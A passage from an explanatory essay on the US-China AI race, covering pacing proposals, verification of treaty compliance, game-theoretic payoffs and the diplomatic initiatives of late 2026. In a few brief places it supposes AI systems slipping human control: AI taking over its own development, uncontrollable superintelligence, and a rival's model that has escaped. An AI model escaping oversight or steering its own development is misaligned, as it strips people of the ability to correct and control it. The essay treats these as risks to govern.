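But restrictions can also provoke China. If it responded by moving a quarter faster than before, it would reach the critical level in 16 months, and the United States could delay by only four months. No one knows which effect would be larger. NDTV reports that China has kept narrowing the gap despite the controls, while Xi Jinping spends heavily to make the country self-sufficient in every part of the technology.

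The plan also depends on China's cooperation, which China has little reason to give. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei contradicts himself by saying that pacing will eventually require Chinese cooperation while also wanting to slow China down and widen the American lead. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. Amodei could reply, as Aschenbrenner argued, that a country with a secure lead can safely be generous in negotiations, but the weaker side would then have to rely on the stronger side's good will.

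All of this assumes that a Chinese lead would be a disaster. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and why it would outweigh China's strength in manufacturing or energy. If nuclear deterrence survives, as Fearon expects, a country that came second would lose influence and money but could still defend itself. Bauschard adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all those other strengths, there is little reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

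Trump's policy has the opposite tension. He talks most about winning, yet NDTV reports that he has been willing to sell China some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, and has held back from tougher action against smuggling. He has other things to weigh, since China can restrict the rare earths that American weapons makers need and American data centres use many Chinese components. So believing in the race does not determine what a government should do. Trump concluded from it that American companies should not slow down, while Amodei concluded that they could if Washington held China back.

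### From the September quarrel to December 2026

The US and Chinese governments did talk. In a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed White House steps, after Xi's state visit in September, to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. On 29 September Trump also announced an agreement with the industry, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

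The voluntary accord asks each company to have internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and a board committee to supervise them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method. The accord kept only the inspection part of Amodei's plan. These measures do not limit how fast a company may improve its models, and Trump continued to support rapid development.

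It is also not clear that the companies slowed down by themselves. Anthropic had delayed training new models by six weeks. But in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that one group had found the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. Both can be true, because a company can pause for six weeks and still move faster over the year if AI does more of the research.

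In the second essay, also published in November, Amodei outlined a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely. He again rejected stopping or pausing, partly because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build AI safely.

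He also described a tension in Anthropic's strategy that resembles the national one. The company hopes to set an example of careful development that others will copy, and it can do this best from the front, but being in front speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to adopt its safety practices. If those practices are inadequate, as he believes, the example does more harm than good. He adds that Amodei concedes a company can set an example from second place.

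Some members of Congress want to go much further than Amodei. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain traits that might lead to it, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Reason*'s November article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. It has not become law. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

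The argument about China is strongest against a measure of this kind. An American law would bind American companies, and in the first row of the table above, a ban that lasted longer than eight months would let China reach superintelligence first. Supporters of a ban could answer that if nobody could control superintelligence, reaching it first would be worth nothing, and an American project would only bring the disaster sooner. They could also argue that if China is mainly following American companies, a ban would slow it too. The bill's opponents therefore need to show that China would go on to build superintelligence alone.

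### Is AI an arms race?

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that "arms race" is the wrong term for competition over AI. An arms race is an unusually rapid build-up of weapons by rivals, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. Armed forces were buying AI, but it accounted for less than 1 percent of the American defence budget. Scharre still saw the competition as risky, because he feared that people who believed in an arms race would cut corners on testing and put unsafe systems into service.

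Spending has since grown enormously. Martin cites a projection that investment in AI will reach as much as 2.5 percent of American GDP in 2027, not far below what the country spends on defence. But most of this money comes from companies building data centres for paying customers. By Scharre's definition it is still commercial investment, and the companies would have reason to invest even if China did not exist. His definition fits less well if a company uses one of those data centres to train a model that can break into military networks, because the company may then have created a weapon that no government ordered.

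A race to superintelligence also requires at least two competitors. Rendall and colleagues argued in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing". They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that surrounded the nuclear race, and Chinese leaders do not talk or act in public as if they were trying to get there first. They add that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its own chip controls.

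According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese programmes such as the 2017 AI development plan and the more recent "AI Plus" initiative aim to bring AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. China's armed forces and security services have also long wanted AI. China is seriously pursuing economic and military strength, but this effort does not require superintelligence.

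China's chip purchases also suggest that it expects a long contest. NDTV reports that Beijing has avoided the H200 chips that Trump was willing to sell, in order to develop its own industry. Refusing them might be sensible for a government that expected to compete for decades, but one that expected the contest to end within two or three years would probably take every good chip it could get.

The gap in chips is very large. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China*, Anthropic's policy paper of May 2026 cites an estimate that Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, will supply only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Huawei would need to increase its output 25-fold to match Nvidia's 2026 output. That would take about 2.3 years if Huawei's output quadrupled every year, and Nvidia's output would have grown by then.

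Yet the gap in models is much smaller. Brookings puts China's best models several months or more behind the American ones, and KPBS reports that by some measures they are just as capable. One reason is that the Huawei figure leaves out some of the computing power Chinese companies use, including Nvidia chips, some of them smuggled, and American chips rented in data centres abroad. Distillation also lets these companies reach a given level of performance with less computing power.

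This evidence can support either side. If Chinese companies stay close mainly by copying, they may find it hard to overtake, and a faster American programme speeds them up too. In the same policy paper, Anthropic instead argues that democracies must lead in AI and that their present task is largely to avoid squandering their advantage in computing power. Chhabra (2025), also speaking for Anthropic, told the Senate that access to advanced chips was the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap.

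### Could China start racing?

China's current behaviour is little guide to what it will do next year. Its leaders could decide to race once they had seen what superintelligence, or something close to it, could do, as Stalin made the atomic bomb an urgent priority after Hiroshima. With a lag of several months, they would not need long to become serious competitors, although the shortage of chips might hold them back.

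China might also already be racing in secret. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking that China is as likely to be racing to superintelligence as not. Suppose also that China would look as it does now 90 percent of the time if it were not racing, and 30 percent of the time if it were racing in secret. The analyst should then put the chance of a secret race at 25 percent. Rendall and colleagues' evidence is a good reason to lower one's estimate, but a cautious government would not ignore a 25 percent chance, and Groves reasoned similarly about Germany in 1944.

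How to act on such an estimate depends on whether American speed affects Chinese choices. A lead is useful protection if China will decide for itself whether to race, but if China would race only in response to the United States, pursuing a lead would bring about the very effort it was meant to guard against. Rendall and colleagues think that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold. They cite an October 2025 NBC News report that some Chinese speakers have begun to discuss superintelligence, so the question may not stay hypothetical for long.

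The small gap also complicates the argument for speed. Supporters cite it to show that any slowdown is dangerous, but in the race models of Armstrong and colleagues, close competitors who can see each other's progress take the greatest risks. A lead of a few months also leaves little to "cash in" for safety. If the United States cannot open a large lead, speeding up exposes it to the dangers of a race without the extra time for safety that Aschenbrenner promised.

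### Who gains from the story?

Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, who concluded in 2026 that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), he and three co-authors treat technology companies as power brokers in the supposed race. Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. The US Air Force's 1961 estimates of Soviet missiles may be an example.

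AI companies have a lot to gain from talk of rivalry with China. If the US government believes that China will exploit any delay, it is less likely to regulate them and more likely to help them build. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, told Global Times that people come to see a company as "strategic infrastructure" if it persuades them that AI will decide the fate of nations. This raises the company's value and makes it harder for newcomers to compete.

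A slowdown can also serve a company's interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race whose pace Amodei wanted to set, and was preparing to go public. Limits on progress tend to protect whoever is ahead when the limits begin. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks the restrictions on China also serve Anthropic's interests, because cheap Chinese models with open designs increasingly threaten its business.

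Yet commercial interest does not predict very well what technology executives say about China. According to Guancha, Amodei is the most outspoken, whereas Altman and Zuckerberg discuss the competition mostly in economic terms and Hassabis rarely mentions China in public. Jensen Huang of Nvidia supports the use of Chinese models. Nvidia sells chips and would gain from a larger market, while Anthropic sells access to models and would gain from weaker Chinese competitors. But Google DeepMind and OpenAI also compete with Chinese models, and their leaders talk about China much less than Amodei does. Conviction probably explains part of the difference. Guancha itself reports that hard-line views on China are deeply held in Silicon Valley and unite people who otherwise disagree, including neoconservatives and AI safety advocates.

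The critics have interests too. *Global Times* belongs to the Chinese state, which would like the United States to lift its export controls. A claim can be true even if the person making it profits from it, so knowing who gains cannot show whether China is racing. But it is a reason to ask for better evidence, especially where only the companies hold that evidence.

### Does talk of a race change what people do?

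In the assurance game with a 20 percent chance of disaster, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to do the same. If American leaders thought China was 50 percent likely to hold back, they should therefore hold back too. But if repeated talk of a race lowered their estimate to 40 percent, they should race, even though nothing about China had changed. China's leaders, seeing this, would then have good reason to race too, which would make the talk of a race self-fulfilling.

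The way people talk about China can also affect cooperation through public opinion. In a letter to Singapore's The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser cites a study in which describing an adversary in negative terms made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. The adviser thinks Amodei's language could therefore undermine the cooperation he says he wants, in Western countries as well as in China, but concedes that the study concerned ordinary citizens and not the leaders who decide.

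That is a large gap, because leaders also learn about China from advisers and intelligence agencies. Researchers could test this more directly by giving randomly chosen officials the same facts about Chinese AI, describing the situation to half as a race and to the other half as a shared danger, and comparing how much risk each group would accept. Even that would measure the effect of a single description, whereas American officials have been hearing about the race for years.

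The events of September 2026 offer mixed evidence. Trump cited the race with China when he rejected a slowdown, but he might have rejected one anyway, since he supports data centres and dislikes regulation for other reasons too. Beijing took offence at Amodei's language, but its foreign ministry responded by calling for more cooperation. Within weeks, the White House was setting up a hotline with China, which Amodei had called a grave danger. Harsh talk about a race did not prevent that small step, though a government gives up much less by reporting an accident to a rival than by agreeing to slow AI development.

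## What could reduce the pressure to accelerate?

Before agreeing to slow AI development, Washington and Beijing would each want to know that the other was slowing down too. The agreement could hold only if each side would detect cheating early enough to respond, or would lose little if the other cheated.

### When restraint can hold

The breakout time is how long a cheat needs to gain an important advantage. The honest side needs time to detect the cheating and then time to respond, for example by restarting its own programme. It is safe if

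detection time + response time < breakout time

If a side that cheats needs 12 months to break out, inspectors notice after four, and the honest side then takes six to catch up, the honest side is safe with two months to spare. If AI starts to do more of the research and the breakout time falls to eight months, the same inspections are too slow.

In practice, inspectors can't guarantee that they will detect a secret project by a given date. Suppose they have a 20 percent chance of finding one each month, the breakout time is 12 months, and a government thinks its rival is as likely to cheat as to comply. The government gains 10 points if both comply. If it catches the rival cheating in time, the race resumes and it gains nothing. The table shows its expected payoff from signing, compared with continuing to race.

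| | Loses 100 if it responds too late | Loses 20 if it responds too late |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs 6 months to respond** | −8 | 2 |
| **Needs 1 month to respond** | 1 | 4 |

A government in the top left-hand box should refuse to sign. It could sign if it learned to respond faster, or if successful cheating could harm it less. Better inspections would also let it sign, since a 40 percent chance of discovering cheating each month would raise the −8 to about 3.

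In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe set similar conditions for an AI agreement. A party that cheats must not be able to keep a secret lead for long, and the lead must not be worth much.

### Counting chips and looking inside data centres

Computing power is the natural thing to limit first because outsiders can see it more easily than any other part of an AI project. If a treaty banned any training run needing 100,000 chips for three months, a cheat that hid 10,000 chips from inspectors would need 30 months for the same run, or about 17 if better methods doubled every year what each chip could do. Even a fairly rough count of chips would therefore give the other side a long time to respond.

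Counting chips does not help if the cheat uses declared chips. A company could claim that its 100,000 chips were running its AI for customers while using them for the banned run, which would cut the breakout time to three months. To catch this, inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing. Tan suggests monitoring built into the hardware, along with compulsory independent safety audits. But closer monitoring would also let inspectors learn more about how a rival builds and uses its AI.

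### Why AI is hard to control by treaty

Vaynman and Volpe's argument centres on this conflict between checking and secrecy. They ask whether outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely it has spread through the economy and the armed forces. Warships look different from cargo ships, so inspectors need little access. Civilian and military nuclear programmes are harder to tell apart, but they occupy a few special facilities, so an inspector in a nuclear power station learns almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft.

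Military uses of AI are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and AI is used nearly everywhere. To find out whether a model is used to plan deliveries or air strikes, an inspector might need to see its code, its training data and its owner's plans for it. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control, and conclude that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would fail.

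They expect AI to move other weapons into the dead zone. For example, a warship without a crew needs no cabins, so it could pass for a cargo ship. But governments can also make military and civilian technology easier to tell apart. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed their long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had put the missiles in underground silos to protect them and kept the space rockets above ground, where they could carry heavier loads. This made the two easy to distinguish, though neither country did it to help the other's analysts.

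Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would deliberately do the same for military AI. Members might put digital watermarks in all military systems, run those systems on special chips or separate networks, and audit one another. They would deny advanced military AI to outsiders that rejected the rules, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts nuclear exports. Companies might join for commercial reasons. The American chemical industry accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

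The cartel would make AI weapons easier to count, but it would not slow the development of AI. A watermark can show that a system is military, but a state could hide a weapon by leaving the watermark out, and auditors would need the same intrusive access as before to find it. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the scheme could work only if the first state to reach AGI did not gain a massive advantage over the others, but people who want to race usually believe that the first state would.

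### What nuclear arms control made visible

Nuclear agreements often did more to inform rivals about each other's arsenals than to shrink those arsenals. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to monitor the other. New START later allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year and required both to exchange data on their missiles and bombers. Such information makes a mistake like the missile gap less likely.

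New START did not cap warheads in storage, though, and China was never a party. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, three years before the treaty expired. Limits can also redirect a race. The 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not warheads, and both sides then put more warheads on each missile.

Some past cheating was caught early and some was not, which is consistent with the test. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty limiting missile defences. It was still under construction, so the United States had years to object, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. Iraq hid its bomb programme more successfully, and inspectors who regularly visited its declared nuclear sites uncovered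 the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991.

The worst case involved biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them, which had no inspection system, and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its full scale only after scientists began defecting in 1989. Secret AI work would be harder to spot than a radar, and Vaynman and Volpe find civilian and military work difficult to separate in biology, among other fields.

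Inspections can slow down a country that cheats, even if they don't catch it immediately. Vaynman and Volpe argue that Iran had much more trouble hiding its nuclear work because it had accepted inspections before it began to pursue a weapons capability.

### Mazarr: losing less to a cheat

Mazarr's strategy depends less on catching anyone. He wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects, and to cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also watch other countries' AI more closely and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind.

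The most important part is resilience, which includes much stronger cybersecurity, protection for power grids and other infrastructure, and practice in keeping essential services going when computers fail. The country would also keep enough means of retaliation that no attacker could expect an AI-assisted strike to go unpunished. Mazarr calls the whole approach Resilient Equilibrium. It would move a government from the left-hand column of the table above to the right, where it can safely sign even though it responds slowly.

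A country can begin this work alone, and most of it threatens nobody. Karl Mueller makes the same point in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, but warns that the measures can be expensive and that private companies may resist them.

But some parts of the strategy conflict. Mazarr's aim is to avoid falling behind, which is more modest than winning because two states can both achieve it. But neither state can measure the gap exactly, so each will want a safety margin, and pursuing those margins could look very much like a race. Mazarr also recommends hiding and dispersing AI facilities to protect them from attack, which would make it harder for inspectors to count chips. Mueller observes that a state can't make itself as safe as possible from attack and also reassure its rival by staying vulnerable.

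Countries would need to back up the promises in Mazarr's plan with their behaviour. Mueller thinks governments believe a rival's actions over its words, so a country that is racing hard will struggle to seem harmless. He adds that rewards for restraint work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves. A lasting exchange of technology would meet that condition better than a single concession, because a country caught cheating would lose access to it.

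Resilience could limit the damage from cyberattacks or an epidemic, but it would do little against a superintelligence that could overcome every defence. If Mazarr is wrong to expect gradual progress, a state that had relied on resilience would still lose almost everything.

### The last stage of a race

Tan, whose model produced the "suicide region", warns that reliable monitoring reduces the pressure to race while both sides are far from AGI but may increase it when one is close. A follower that learns from this monitoring that its rival is about to succeed may cause a disaster by deploying its own unsafe system to avoid losing everything.

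Tan proposes combining verification with an agreement to share the benefits of AGI. The size of the share matters a great deal. In the earlier example from Tan's model, AGI is 80 percent likely to be safe, costs 8 to build and would do each side 1,000 points of harm if it failed. States that share nothing are willing to deploy AGI once it is worth 10 to them, but the two would do best together by waiting until it was worth 510. Giving the loser of the race a quarter of AGI's value raises the deployment threshold only from 10 to 20. Raising it to 510 would require giving the loser 49 percent.

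Such a promise would be difficult to enforce, because nobody could make a state that had just won a decisive strategic advantage share its gains. The two sides would therefore have to start sharing before either had won, perhaps by owning a project jointly. Tan also suggests that developers deposit money that they would lose if they deployed AGI without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the harm to each side to remove the incentive completely, which Tan accepts is impossible if the harm is global ruin. A smaller deposit could still discourage developers from risking lesser disasters.

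### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

The talks of late 2026 fell well short of any of this. In its account of the September summit, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and the hotline for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Shortly before the two presidents met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still listed creating a direct channel among his aims, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

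After that meeting, in Shenzhen, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he added this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appears in no written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it or which operations count as major. Even a state that kept the promise could gain little safety from it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

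On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. This was a change for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China, but he gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Trump, Xi and Putin had met the day before. Their statement, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), reaffirms that nobody can win a nuclear war and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. It does not mention AI. Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the declaration also gives no date for the dialogue and does not commit the three countries to reducing their arsenals. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association thought the meeting could at best start a process leading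 to sustained talks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

Six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of problems and shut down systems that go wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that a French group, CeSIA, complained that it is too weak.

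The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on the world on 23 November to agree within a year on a global framework for AI with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue as president of the G20 in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

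| Initiative | What it commits anyone to | How others would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| **US-China dialogue and incident channel** | Talking, and setting up the channel | Only if an unreported incident came to light |
| **US-China understanding on military AI** | Involving a person in major military operations | No method announced |
| **US-Russia-China declaration** | Holding talks on nuclear risks, with no date | The talks would not happen |
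| **Paris Call** | Some outside testing, early warnings and shutdowns by the companies that signed | Partly through the outside testers |
| **Manchester Compact** | Nothing yet | Not yet decided |
| **UN secretary-general's appeal** | Nothing yet | Not yet decided |

None of these limits how fast anyone develops AI. The incident channel may be the most useful in the short term, because a government that learns promptly that a rival's model has escaped is less likely to mistake the damage for an attack. The government would still have to decide whether to believe the rival, since an attacker could use the channel to call a deliberate attack an accident.

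### Would an agreement bind only the honest side?

Some doubt that a stricter agreement would help. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Sceptics argue that a democracy could not break a treaty for long without being exposed through its journalists, courts or talkative private companies, while a one-party state could order a laboratory to continue in secret. If it did, the treaty would slow only the country that complied.

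The Soviet biological programme is good evidence for the sceptics. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union used the opportunity to extend its lead. Yet the United States lost little security, because it relied on nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The episode suggests that a state may well cheat when nobody inspects it, but also that its rival can sometimes tolerate the cheating. If AI can bring a decisive strategic advantage, the United States could not tolerate cheating on AI limits, and the sceptics are right to demand inspections before accepting any.

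Supporters can reply that refusing to sign does not stop a rival from working in secret and only means that no inspectors are looking. They can also design an agreement so that each side is ready to resume work as soon as it catches the other cheating. But a cheat can use the same readiness, so standby helps only if it shortens the honest side's response time by more than it shortens the cheat's breakout time. If keeping teams and data centres on standby cut the response time from six months to one, but also cut the breakout time from 12 months to seven, inspectors would still have six months to find the cheating.

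The openness that worries the sceptics could also let China learn a good deal about American compliance from newspapers and court cases. The United States would depend more on inspections, and China would give up more secrecy by allowing them, so Beijing would probably want something in return. Access to advanced chips is one of the few things Washington could offer, but the Commerce Department restricted it further on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit.
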